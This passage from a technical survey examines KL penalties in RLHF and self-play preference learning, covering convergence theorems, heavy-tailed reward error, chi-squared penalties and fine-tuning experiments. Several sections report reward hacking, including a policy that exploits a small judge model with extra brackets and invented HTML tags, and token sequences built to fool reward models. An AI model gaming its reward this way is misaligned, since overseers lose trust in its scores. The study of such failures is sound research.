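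With resets, the number of gradient steps grows more slowly as ε shrinks than it does with a fixed reference. In the example at ε = 0.01, dividing the number of rounds by the error tolerance gives a rough estimate of 4 × 10¹⁰ steps, far more than the fixed penalty seems to need. At ε = 0.00001, the same calculation gives about 10²⁰ steps, while a fixed reference needs at least 5 × 10³⁴. The bound for resets is probably very loose. In the paper's run on a modified version of the example, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the long plateau. The theorem doesn't cover the common practice of taking only one to four gradient steps on each batch, because those rounds stop too early.

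### Self-play policy gradient

These theorems are about rewards, not preference games. The closest result for games is in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), which studies *self-play policy gradient*. In this method, the current policy generates both responses, and each gradient step treats the opponent as fixed.

Let y and y′ be the two responses, let w be 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and write h(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The weights move in the direction opposite to

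[∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)] · [τ · (h(y) − h(y′)) − (w − ½)]

Up to a constant, this is the gradient of the squared loss

[h(y) − h(y′) − (w − ½)/τ]²

which is the loss of *online IPO*. Apart from a step that clips extreme values, the two methods are the same algorithm, so any theorem about one applies to the other. Earlier work had shown that their gradients agree on average and that online IPO converges, but gave no rate.

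The equivalence with a game also lets us carry over the collapse example, although neither paper does so. Suppose that

P(y ≻ y′) = ½ + ½ · (r(y) − r(y′))

At ε = 0.01, response 1 beats response 2 in 51.5% of comparisons and always beats every bad response, so it is a Condorcet winner. A response's margin against the current policy is half its reward advantage. Self-play policy gradient with exact gradients therefore follows the same path as REINFORCE with half the learning rate and twice the penalty strength. In this game, a policy's duality gap equals its shortfall in reward, so the exponential lower bounds also apply to the original preference game.

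### Conditions on the policy class

Tiapkin and colleagues rule out such stalls by assumption. They assume that a small change in the weights changes the policy by at most G times as much, that the penalised payoff is a smooth function of the weights, and that noise in the gradient shrinks as batches grow. They also assume that the squared length of the gradient is at least 2m times the remaining gap in the regularised game (defined as half the duality gap), apart from an error that reflects what the network can't represent. If coverage collapses, the gradient almost vanishes at a poor policy, and m becomes too small to be useful. To keep m away from zero, the algorithm may correct the weights after each step, for instance by clipping them, as long as the correction never widens the gap.

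The theorem adds a condition on the penalty:

τ · m ≥ G²

As in the mirror-descent proof, the penalty has to compensate for an opponent that changes with every step, which also moves the best reply.

The penalties used in practice are too small to meet this condition. If n responses all tie, the reference model is uniform, and each response has one parameter, then m is at most τ/n and G² is at least ½, so τ must be at least √(n/2). That is 1 for two responses and about 7 for 100. With τ = 7, even the strongest preference could change the odds between two responses by at most about 15%. The condition is sufficient, but Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether it is necessary. They report that with a small penalty the gap sometimes rises during training.

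When all the conditions hold and gradients are exact, the gap shrinks exponentially, down to a floor set by the network's limitations. With sampled comparisons, the guarantee holds for the last policy with high probability. For a single prompt and one parameter per response, reaching a gap of ε in the regularised game takes about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For many prompts and a richer policy class, it takes about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. Batch size must grow in proportion to the number of updates so far, because noise also affects the estimate of the best reply, which changes during training.

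The richer class must be *Fisher non-degenerate*, meaning that every change of weights alters the policy by at least a minimum amount. A standard transformer doesn't satisfy this, because doubling the weights that produce an attention layer's queries and halving those that produce its keys leaves the output unchanged. The theorem therefore applies to smaller, non-redundant models, even though training a language model with online IPO uses the same update.

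### The proximal loop

Tiapkin and colleagues use an outer loop, a *proximal point* method, to remove the condition on τ. Each round keeps the penalty of strength τ towards the original reference model and adds a second penalty, of strength τ′, towards the policy from the previous round. Together these act as a single penalty of strength τ + τ′ towards a geometric mixture of the two policies. The trainer can make τ′ large enough for self-play policy gradient to solve each round reliably, even if τ is small.

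After k rounds,

KL(π_τ ‖ π_k) ≤ (1 + τ/(2τ′))^(−k) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_0) + 2e/τ²

where π_τ is the equilibrium of the regularised game and e measures the error left in each round. With τ = 0.01 and τ′ = 1, the first term halves every 139 rounds. With τ′ = 7, the value that 100 tied responses would require, it takes 971. The combined method has the same dependence on ε as self-play policy gradient alone, and its guarantee again covers the last policy with high probability.

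The loop converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game, not the original one, because it never removes the penalty to the first reference model. COMAL drops that penalty and keeps only the one to the moving reference model. The theorem allows any positive τ up to 1, so the proximal loop can still get close to an equilibrium of the original game by using a small τ, as EGPO does. But a small τ makes it harder to solve each round accurately enough. At τ = 0.01, the bound on the final gap multiplies the error e by more than two million.

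Resetting the reference policy, as in APMD, isn't enough to remove the fixed penalty from a preference game. If the reward in each round were the win rate against the latest policy, solving each round exactly would give multiplicative-weights updates, which spiral outwards in the three-response cycle. COMAL avoids the spiral, but its convergence theorem doesn't bound the number of gradient steps. Chen and colleagues' theorem for the unpenalised game assumes exact updates, and their evidence for neural policies is experimental.

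## Proofs about faulty reward and preference models

The KL penalty is used largely to limit the damage from a faulty reward model. But at common penalty strengths, the proved limit on that damage is loose, and it fails altogether if the reward model's errors can be extreme. A heavier penalty or a more cautious reward model gives stronger guarantees.

### How drift amplifies errors

Write r̂(y) for the learned score, r(y) for the true one, and ε for the root-mean-square error r̂ − r on the reference model's own responses. As the policy moves, it gives more weight to some of these errors than the reference model did. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the result with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a single prompt, their bound is

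|average error under π| ≤ ε · √W(π), where W(π) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y)

W(π) is 1 when the two policies agree. In general it is one plus the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of drift.

Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless response once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores it 1 instead of 0 but makes no other mistakes. Then ε is only 0.01. If a policy gives this response half the time, W is 2,500, so the bound is 0.5, which is also the true average error.

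The KL penalty cancels out of this bound because it appears in both the learned and the true objective, and Tang and colleagues subtract one from the other. It still helps indirectly, by limiting W. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum never multiplies a probability by more than e^(1/τ), so errors grow by a factor of at most e^(1/(2τ)), which is 2.7 at τ = 0.5 and 148 at τ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the only limit is 1/√p, where p is the smallest reference probability. For the 100-token answers of earlier sections, that limit is e^50. The penalty therefore gives a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the text. At τ = 0.1, however, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.007.

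A second bound uses the KL divergence directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that if the errors lie in an interval of length M, moving from the reference model to π changes the average error by at most M · √(KL/2). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) has a version for rewards that are unbounded but rarely far from their mean, where the change is at most √(2σ² · KL) and σ measures the spread. With M = 1, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1, but the penalised optimum can have a much larger divergence. Its penalised score is at least as high as the reference model's, and for scores between 0 and 1 this guarantees only that the average error changes by at most M/(2τ), which is informative only for τ above ½.

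Wahi adds that a limit on the error doesn't guarantee any improvement, and that distance is a poor guide to risk. A reward model that adds the same constant to every score is wrong everywhere but does no harm, while in the example with the worthless response, a KL divergence of 0.1 is enough to raise that response's probability from 0.01% to 2.3%.

Tang and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. If annotators label different prompts from those that users send, this mismatch also multiplies the error, and a penalty on responses can't reduce it. Training code also often clips the log ratio between the two policies to keep rare samples from destabilising the run. With a threshold of 5, a response with a log ratio of 20 is penalised as if its log ratio were 5. The penalty therefore understates the change most for the responses that have moved furthest, and more data doesn't correct this.

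### Heavy-tailed reward error

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) extends the fast learning rates of KL-penalised methods to cases where no candidate reward model is exactly right. Its regret bounds include a separate term for this misspecification, but they assume light-tailed noise and do not cover heavy-tailed reward errors.

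Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show why heavy tails are a problem. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Their construction starts from the scores that the reference model's responses receive:

1. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions.
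3. Scale down all other responses by a common factor.

The responses above the threshold now contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the average score. The KL cost is about

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(score > t) )

For a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/P(score > t)) grows more slowly than t, so this KL penalty shrinks to zero as the threshold t rises. If the tail were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t and the penalty would level off.

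For example, suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, and c = 10. Every policy in the table then scores about 15 points higher on average than the reference model.

| Threshold t | Reference model's chance of exceeding t | New policy's chance | KL divergence | W(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
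| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The last policy differs from the reference model in one response out of 100,000. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average can't have changed by more than 0.00001, so almost all of the 15-point gain is error. As c and the threshold increase, the learned reward grows without limit while the divergence still approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, it then approaches the reference model's. They also show how to turn the new distribution over whole texts into next-token probabilities, so the result applies to language models.

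Increasing τ doesn't help. The constant Z in the penalised optimum is the average of exp(r̂(y)/τ) over the reference model's responses. With heavy-tailed scores this average is infinite for every τ, so the penalised objective has no maximum. The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores and little drift exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

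If the error is instead independent of true quality, and Z is finite, the factor exp(r̂/τ) splits into one factor for quality and one for error. The penalised optimum therefore has the same distribution of quality as it would with a perfect reward model, and a weaker penalty always gives higher quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper bound, it grows without limit as τ goes to zero.

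Independence matters as much as light tails. In one of their examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with quality between −1 and 1. These errors are normal with mean zero and variance 4. Responses with extremely high scores then come almost entirely from this middle group, so selecting for the score can't raise average quality above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the group, responses with quality near 1 need the least error to reach a high score.)

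Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores too highly. A policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of 13. A bounded reward rules out the problem, and technically so does any limit on text length, because a finite set of texts can't have a heavy tail. But a few sufficiently extreme scores would have much the same effect as a heavy tail.

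In the last column of the table, W grows as the KL divergence shrinks, which suggests constraining a different divergence. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with a *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that includes log W(π). They prove that capping this divergence limits the average reward for a class of heavy-tailed reward distributions. In their experiments, which included token sequences designed to fool the reward model, stronger members of the family kept learned and true rewards better aligned than KL did.

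### Why a chi-squared penalty works

Even with bounded rewards, a KL penalty can fail to protect a policy trained on a fixed dataset. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) seek a guarantee under *single-policy coverage* that the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

One example has four possible responses. The reference model gives a safe response, worth ½, half the time. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and the fourth is worth 0. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but the trainer doesn't know which. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two possible reward models then fit the data equally well, and training may pick the wrong one.

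With the wrong reward model and τ = 0.05, RLHF and DPO would both reach the same KL-penalised policy, which gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. A larger τ helps, but even the best τ does about 0.03 worse than always giving the safe response. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which no τ works well.

Their method, *χPO*, adds a chi-squared penalty of the same strength. At τ = 0.05, the resulting policy gives the worthless rare response only 0.5% of the time and loses about 0.003. In code, this is a one-line change to DPO, which replaces log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) with

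π(y)/π_ref(y) + log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

and clips the difference between the two responses. The logarithm still comes from a KL penalty, which keeps every probability above zero so that the reward can be recovered from the policy. Any positive weight on it gives the same guarantee. The protection comes from the first term.

The new term works because it grows faster than the possible error. By the bound of Tang and colleagues, a policy's learned reward can exceed its true reward by at most ε · √W(π). The penalty subtracts an amount proportional to τ · W(π), and for any policy at all

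ε · √W − τ · W ≤ ε²/(4τ)

No amount of drift can therefore make an overrated policy look much better than it is. The KL divergence is too small for this argument to work, because for a rare response it grows only like the logarithm of W. In the first example of this section, √W was 50 and the KL divergence was 3.9. In the optimal policy, the KL penalty lets a probability grow by a factor of up to e^(1/τ), while χPO's penalty lets it grow by a factor of only about 1 + 1/τ. At τ = 0.05, these factors are 485 million and 21.

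A heavier penalty also suppresses good responses, which adds about τ · W(π*) to the loss relative to a comparison policy π*. With the best τ, the total loss is of order √(W(π*)/n), up to a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy class that contains the penalised optimum. The best τ depends on quantities that the trainer doesn't know.

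Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates against a baseline.

| Penalty strength τ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The results show no clear difference with the standard settings in the first row, but χPO does better when trainers weaken the penalty or train for longer.

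*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) disputes how far this protection goes. It proves that a single comparison involving a poor response can lead DPO, IPO and χPO to a very bad policy, even if the data cover the good responses well. The two results are probably compatible because Huang and colleagues also assume a limit on the rewards a policy can imply. Without this limit, one chance win can raise a rare response's probability indefinitely under either penalty.

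### Protection without a KL term

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang et al., 2025) corrects the reward model instead of restraining the policy. Its method, *PET*, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. First, it samples 64 responses per prompt and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest. Then it adjusts the reward model to lower the scores of the kept responses relative to a reference policy's responses, while still fitting the human comparisons. An overrated response therefore loses its high score unless the comparisons support it.

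They then trained one-billion-parameter summarisation models with PPO, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL | Win rate without penalty | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, while the pessimistic one gave the best result of the four. The gain over ordinary penalised PPO was only 0.6 points, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty can be replaced than that it hurts performance. On a second task, film reviews with positive sentiment, the gap was wider, at 98.3% against 91.8%.

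PET's theorem contains no KL term, but it covers only policies that pick the best of n samples from a base model. Such a policy can make a response at most n times as likely as the base model does, and Wahi cites a bound that limits its KL divergence from the base model to 3.2 for n = 64. The theorem therefore still relies on closeness to the base model, and it doesn't cover the PPO policy with a divergence of 114.

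*Gradient regularisation* is based on a different idea, that reward hacking tends to exploit narrow peaks in the learned reward. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, which steers training towards flat regions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that if true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a reward model that scores two similar responses very differently must be wrong about at least one. Suppose true scores differ by at most D between similar responses, and the policy produces, with probability q, a similar pair whose learned scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than D. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses is then at least

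2q · (σ(K) − σ(D))²

above the loss of the true reward. With K = 2, D = 0.5 and q = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013.

This shows that the reward model is inaccurate in sharp regions, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate in flat ones. A reward model could overrate a broad class of responses evenly, and gradient regularisation would then move the policy towards them. The link between flat regions of the parameters and flat regions of the reward also assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed, which doesn't hold for text.

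The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The first three rows of the table give win rates on general instructions, and the last two give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
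| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion, program checks answers | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion, language model judges answers | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the mathematics results, the penalty's value depended heavily on the reward. Dropping the penalty made almost no difference when a program checked the answers. With a small language model as judge, unregularised training cut accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while the KL penalty prevented the collapse. In similar runs with a smaller model, the policy had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularisation requires a second gradient calculation per update. In one setup, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

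### The equilibrium of the wrong game

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a preference model's errors can't be heavy-tailed. This rules out the worst case that Kwa and colleagues describe, with or without a KL penalty. But if the preference matrix is wrong, an algorithm that solves the game still finds the equilibrium for that matrix, not for the true preferences. The next calculations are inferences from the definitions, not published theorems.

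If every learned win rate is within e of the true rate, the learned equilibrium has a duality gap of at most 2e in the true game, even without a KL penalty. This is because no opponent beats it more than half the time in the learned game, so none beats it more than ½ + e of the time in the true one.

However, a preference model trained on the reference model's responses may be accurate only on average. Suppose the reference model gives response z once in 10,000 samples, and all other responses tie with each other. The learned model predicts that z beats each of them 90% of the time, but people always prefer the other response. The average error is tiny because few training pairs contain z. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium of the learned game is still to always give z, and its true duality gap is 1, the largest possible.

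With a penalty, the odds that the policy outputs z are about 10⁻⁴ · e^(0.4/τ). The probability of z is 0.5% at τ = 0.1 and 23% at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.02, the policy almost always outputs z, so the penalty no longer protects against the error.

The penalty has the same effect if the preference model rates z correctly. At τ = 0.1, the policy would still give this excellent response only 0.5% of the time, leaving a true gap of 0.80. A KL penalty limits how often the policy gives a rare response, whether the model overrates that response or it really is better.

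In games, a heavier penalty can't fully solve this problem. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences. They construct two games with the same reference model, which covers an equilibrium of each well. With any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/16 in at least one of the games, on the scale used here. As in the earlier theorems for fixed datasets, the data must also cover possible opponents.

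A self-play version of χPO has a guarantee for the original game, under a stronger condition. It fits a preference model to the dataset, then updates the policy with a chi-squared and KL penalty that weakens as the number of rounds grows. The mixture of its policies has a small duality gap if the data cover an opposing policy that does nearly as well against the mixture as the best opponent does. The data can therefore cover some policies poorly, as long as they cover at least one such strong opponent well.

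Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the current policy's own responses. People then reject z as soon as it becomes common, and the preference model can learn from the rejections. Huang and colleagues note that this online feedback reduces overoptimisation but is often too expensive to collect. An unpenalised method that relies on a fixed preference model lacks this correction.

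## Simulations on small games

In a small simulated game, researchers choose every win probability, so they can compute the equilibrium and measure each policy's duality gap exactly. No one can do this for human preferences over text. Simulations therefore give the clearest evidence on cycling, bias and speed. But in most of them the algorithm receives exact win probabilities, or enough samples to estimate them closely, so they provide little evidence about learning from limited data.

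### Cycling and bias with three responses

Liu and colleagues tested COMAL on a cycle of three responses. B beats A in 90% of comparisons, C beats B in 90%, and A beats C in 80%. The only equilibrium chooses A and C with probability 4/11 each and B with probability 3/11. Every algorithm starts from a policy that chooses A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. This policy has a duality gap of 0.28. INPO and COMAL use τ = 0.1.

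| Algorithm | What happens to the last policy |
|---|---|
| Mirror descent without a penalty | circles the equilibrium and moves away from it |
| Iterative IPO | the same |
| SPPO | almost the same |
| Iterative DPO | jumps between policies that nearly always give one response |
| INPO | settles at a different policy |
| COMAL | reaches the equilibrium |

Mirror descent without a penalty is the same algorithm as multiplicative weights. With the step size of 0.3 that Liu and colleagues used, the earlier analysis of the spiral predicts one full circle about every 100 updates near this equilibrium. The KL divergence from equilibrium doubles about every 180 updates.

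Iterative DPO is less stable. Liu and colleagues explain that each round ends near a policy that always gives one response, and the next round's comparisons favour the response that beats it. Larger steps probably contribute too. Near a tie, a Bradley–Terry score is about four times the corresponding margin in win rate, so DPO's steps are about four times as large for the same η. With steps that large, the divergence would double about every 11 updates.

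INPO doesn't cycle, but the penalty moves its limit. Solving the equilibrium condition for this game gives a policy with A at 27.5%, B at 28.0% and C at 44.5%. The same condition gives an exact formula for the duality gap of any regularised equilibrium in the original game:

gap(π_τ) = 2τ · [max_y log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref)]

Here the gap is 0.059. An opponent that always gives C beats the policy 52.9% of the time, because the policy too rarely gives A, the only response that beats C.

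COMAL ran for 200 rounds, with 25 inner updates in each. Near the equilibrium, 25 updates reduce the KL distance to a round's solution by only about three-quarters. COMAL's theorem for approximate solutions requires far more accuracy, allowing an error of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the earlier three-response example. The run still converges, so the theorem's error limits are far stricter than this game requires. By a linear approximation, each round multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by about 0.77, compared with 0.19 for an exact round. With fewer than about ten inner updates per round, the same approximation predicts an outward spiral, because resetting the reference policy that often makes COMAL behave much like multiplicative weights.

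Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting, where good play has to be partly random. Standard deep reinforcement learning methods had poor last-iterate convergence even in this small game. The result shows that the difficulty extends to policies stored in neural networks, although Kuhn poker isn't a preference game, since the players hold different cards and take turns.

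### Speed and bias in random games

Chen and colleagues compared optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) with six other methods on random preference matrices. In the tabular runs, each of the ten responses had its own parameter. The penalised methods used τ = 0.001 and a uniform reference model.

OMWU's duality gap shrank exponentially in every tabular game, as the theorem predicts. Convergence was faster in games where the matrix had a larger smallest positive singular value, which roughly means that any departure from equilibrium gives some response a clear advantage. The gap for the penalised methods levelled off at a value that depends on τ.

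That remaining gap is small. If the regularised equilibrium at most doubles any response's reference probability, the formula above limits the gap to 0.0014. The best opponent then wins at most 50.07% of the time, and detecting an advantage that small with 95% confidence would take about 1.4 million comparisons. The difference between this gap and OMWU's looks large on a logarithmic plot that extends down to 10⁻⁶. The uniform reference helps keep the bias small, because no response can exceed ten times its reference probability. With a language model as the reference, the ratio can be far larger.

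The precision of these runs also depends on knowing the matrix. Zhang's lower bound for noisy comparisons implies that reaching a gap of 0.001 with ten responses takes on the order of 10 million comparisons in the worst case, and reaching a gap of 10⁻⁶ takes 10 trillion. With any realistic amount of data, estimation error would hide the advantage OMWU gains by removing this bias.

The choice of games also favours the theorem. To build a matrix, Chen and colleagues pick m random policies that give every response a positive probability, then construct random preferences under which each of these policies ties with every response, so any game with m of at least 1 has a full-support equilibrium. All their games have 10 or 100 responses, and a random matrix with an even number of responses would almost never have such an equilibrium.

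The tests also include m = 0, where the matrix is random and the theorem's assumption fails. Such a game almost always has a single equilibrium, so Wei and colleagues' theorem covers it. The tests therefore leave out games with several equilibria but none with full support, which are probably the usual case for text.

The step sizes are far larger than the theorems allow. Converted to the theorem's units, OMWU's learning rate in the tabular runs is η = 3.6, but the theorem requires η below 1 when the largest margin is ½. This limit is probably stricter than necessary, because in the unanimous three-response cycle the eigenvalue calculation from the OMWU section gives local convergence for any η below 2. The same conversion gives η = 4 for EGPO, the extragradient method, so its higher final gap comes from the penalty rather than from smaller steps.

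### Why the nested methods failed

The methods with nested optimisation (SPPO, MPO and ONPO) all failed to converge, although Chen and colleagues searched many combinations of settings. These methods also took 3 to 10 times as long to run as the others, even though each inner loop ran for at most ten gradient steps.

ONPO's failure is the most informative because its exact updates are the same as OMWU's, so its target and theory can't explain why OMWU converged and ONPO didn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that ten inner steps may be too few, and a rough calculation supports this. When ten responses are about equally likely, each gradient step on SPPO's squared loss reduces the remaining distance to the exact update by a fraction equal to 0.2 times the inner learning rate. Ten steps therefore complete only about 6% of an update at the chosen rate of 0.03, and about 18% at 0.1, the highest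 rate in the search.

The stopping rule makes this worse. SPPO's inner loop ends early if the loss changes by no more than 0.00001 between steps. At ONPO's chosen settings, the loss starts at no more than about 0.000025 and falls by less than 1% per step, so the same rule would stop its loop almost immediately.

An inner learning rate of about 5 would nearly complete such an update in one step, but the search didn't include rates that high. The results show that a method with a good convergence theorem can perform badly when its inner problems are poorly solved. They are weak evidence that nested methods fail even with a well-tuned inner loop.

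### From a table to a network

In the neural runs, a three-layer network with hidden layers of width 10 chooses among 100 responses. OMWU again outperformed the other methods, although Chen and colleagues report linear convergence only for the tabular runs. OMWU's best learning rate was the highest they tried, so a higher one might have done better.

These runs test whether the update works when responses share weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. However, the network's last layer alone has 1,000 weights for 100 responses, so it can represent practically any policy. A language model has far more possible responses than weights, so it can't adjust each response's probability separately.

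The network receives random noise in place of a prompt, so the runs can't show whether training on one prompt improves answers to another, as fine-tuning should. The implementation also draws pairs uniformly from all the responses, which isn't practical for language models. Chen and colleagues didn't test any language models.

### When the payoff is wrong

In all these games, the algorithm optimises the true preferences, so a penalty can only bias the result. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, give an example where it helps. Two players choose numbers y and y′. The first tries to raise, and the second to lower,

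f(y, y′) = (y − 1)(y′ − 1) − (α/2) · y² + (α/2) · y′²

The true payoff has α = 2, but the algorithm is given only a surrogate with α = 1. The true equilibrium is y = −0.2 and y′ = 0.6, while the surrogate's is y = 0 and y′ = 1. Play starts at a reference point close to the true equilibrium, on the side away from the surrogate's. Over 20 updates, a penalty for moving away from the reference kept the players from reaching the surrogate's equilibrium, and a well-tuned penalty brought them to the true one faster.

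This example is unusually favourable to a penalty. The surrogate is wrong almost everywhere, not just far from the reference. The true payoff equals the surrogate plus ½ · y′² − ½ · y², which penalises each player by half their squared distance from zero. If the reference were zero, a squared-distance penalty of that strength would restore the true game exactly.

The position of the reference matters just as much. If the reference were y = 0 and y′ = 2, beyond the surrogate's equilibrium, the same penalty would lead to y = 0.2 and y′ = 1.4, twice as far from the true equilibrium as the unpenalised result. A penalty corrects for a faulty payoff only if it moves the result in the opposite direction from the error, and a trainer who knows only the surrogate can't tell whether it does.

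A second example from Tang and colleagues tests diversity, using points in a plane as responses, with the high-reward ones along a curve. SPPO's samples gathered around a single point, while a penalty towards a uniform reference kept them spread out. This penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), reverses the usual order of the two policies and becomes infinite if the trained policy assigns zero probability to any response that the reference can give.

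The duality gap can't detect this loss of variety, because any mix of equally good, unbeaten points is an equilibrium. Exact multiplicative weights would keep such points in their initial proportions, so SPPO's collapse probably comes from small differences in reward, from sampling, or from the way SPPO fits each new policy.

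## Fine-tuning experiments with language models

In the most direct test, adding a KL penalty to SPPO, a self-play method without one, raised its benchmark scores and made its responses more varied. In other experiments, methods that update or drop the reference model did better than methods that keep it fixed. Almost all of these comparisons also change something else, such as the step size, the number of fits per round or the code.

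### Adding a penalty to SPPO

RSPO is SPPO with one extra term in the loss, so Tang and colleagues could train the same model with and without a penalty. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, each on a third of about 60,000 prompts. In each round, the model generated five responses per prompt, and PairRM, a small preference model, compared them.

Tang and colleagues' main benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. A GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so researchers usually report a *length-controlled* win rate, which adjusts for length. Tang and colleagues also measured variety with *Self-BLEU*, which rises when several answers to the same prompt share more of their wording.

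| Penalty added to SPPO | Length-controlled win rate, round 3 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The ordinary KL penalty accounts for most of the gain. The best run weighted it at 0.5 and the reversed version at 0.1. These weights aren't values of τ, because the rest of the loss is on a different scale. The chi-squared penalty helped much less, although Huang and colleagues favour it on theoretical grounds for fixed datasets. SPPO's answers became slightly less varied over the three rounds, while every penalty in the table made them more varied. But Self-BLEU compares only wording, so it can't show whether SPPO suffers from coverage collapse.

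The best penalised run trailed SPPO after one round, at 23.2% against 24.8%, but led by one point after two rounds and by seven after three. More training didn't help SPPO catch up. In nine rounds of a replication, its best score was 29.2%, again in the third round.

Tang and colleagues suggest that SPPO learns to exploit PairRM's errors. PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters, and the penalty keeps the policy closer to responses that PairRM can evaluate reliably. They also trained Llama-3-8B with an 8-billion-parameter preference model and report an improvement of only 0.44 points. If this figure compares RSPO with SPPO, as the context suggests, a better preference model removed most of the need for a penalty, much as a pessimistic reward model did for PPO.

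The lengths of the answers fit this explanation less well. The original Mistral model's answers average 1,676 characters, so a pull towards it should shorten the trained model's answers. But those answers grew longer as Tang and colleagues strengthened the KL or chi-squared penalty. Only the reversed KL penalty shortened them, and strengthening it also lowered the win rate. The ordinary KL penalty may therefore help in some way other than keeping the trained model close to the reference model.

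With the small preference model, the penalty raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% and Gemma-2-2B's from 50.5% to 51.8%. On 805 questions, the difference between two models' win rates has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so the Gemma result could easily be chance. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty for each base model but ran SPPO with its default settings, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

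### Resetting the reference model in COMAL

Liu and colleagues compared three ways of handling the reference model. INPO keeps the initial model as its reference throughout, COMAL replaces the reference every six rounds, and iterative IPO replaces it every round. Iterative IPO therefore has no lasting penalty, and approximates multiplicative weights. Training lasted up to 18 rounds of about 10,000 prompts each. Instead of human annotators, Liu and colleagues used two reward models with 8 billion parameters each, and decided every comparison by averaging their predicted win probabilities. They used the same two reward models to evaluate the final models.

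The results for Qwen2.5-7B are the easiest to interpret because INPO, iterative IPO and COMAL all used the same step size, η = 500. INPO won 49.6% of its comparisons with iterative IPO, so its weak fixed penalty (τ of about 0.0007) made no visible difference. COMAL, which resets the reference model occasionally, won 57.9% of its comparisons with INPO, which never resets it, and 56.9% with iterative IPO, which resets it every round.

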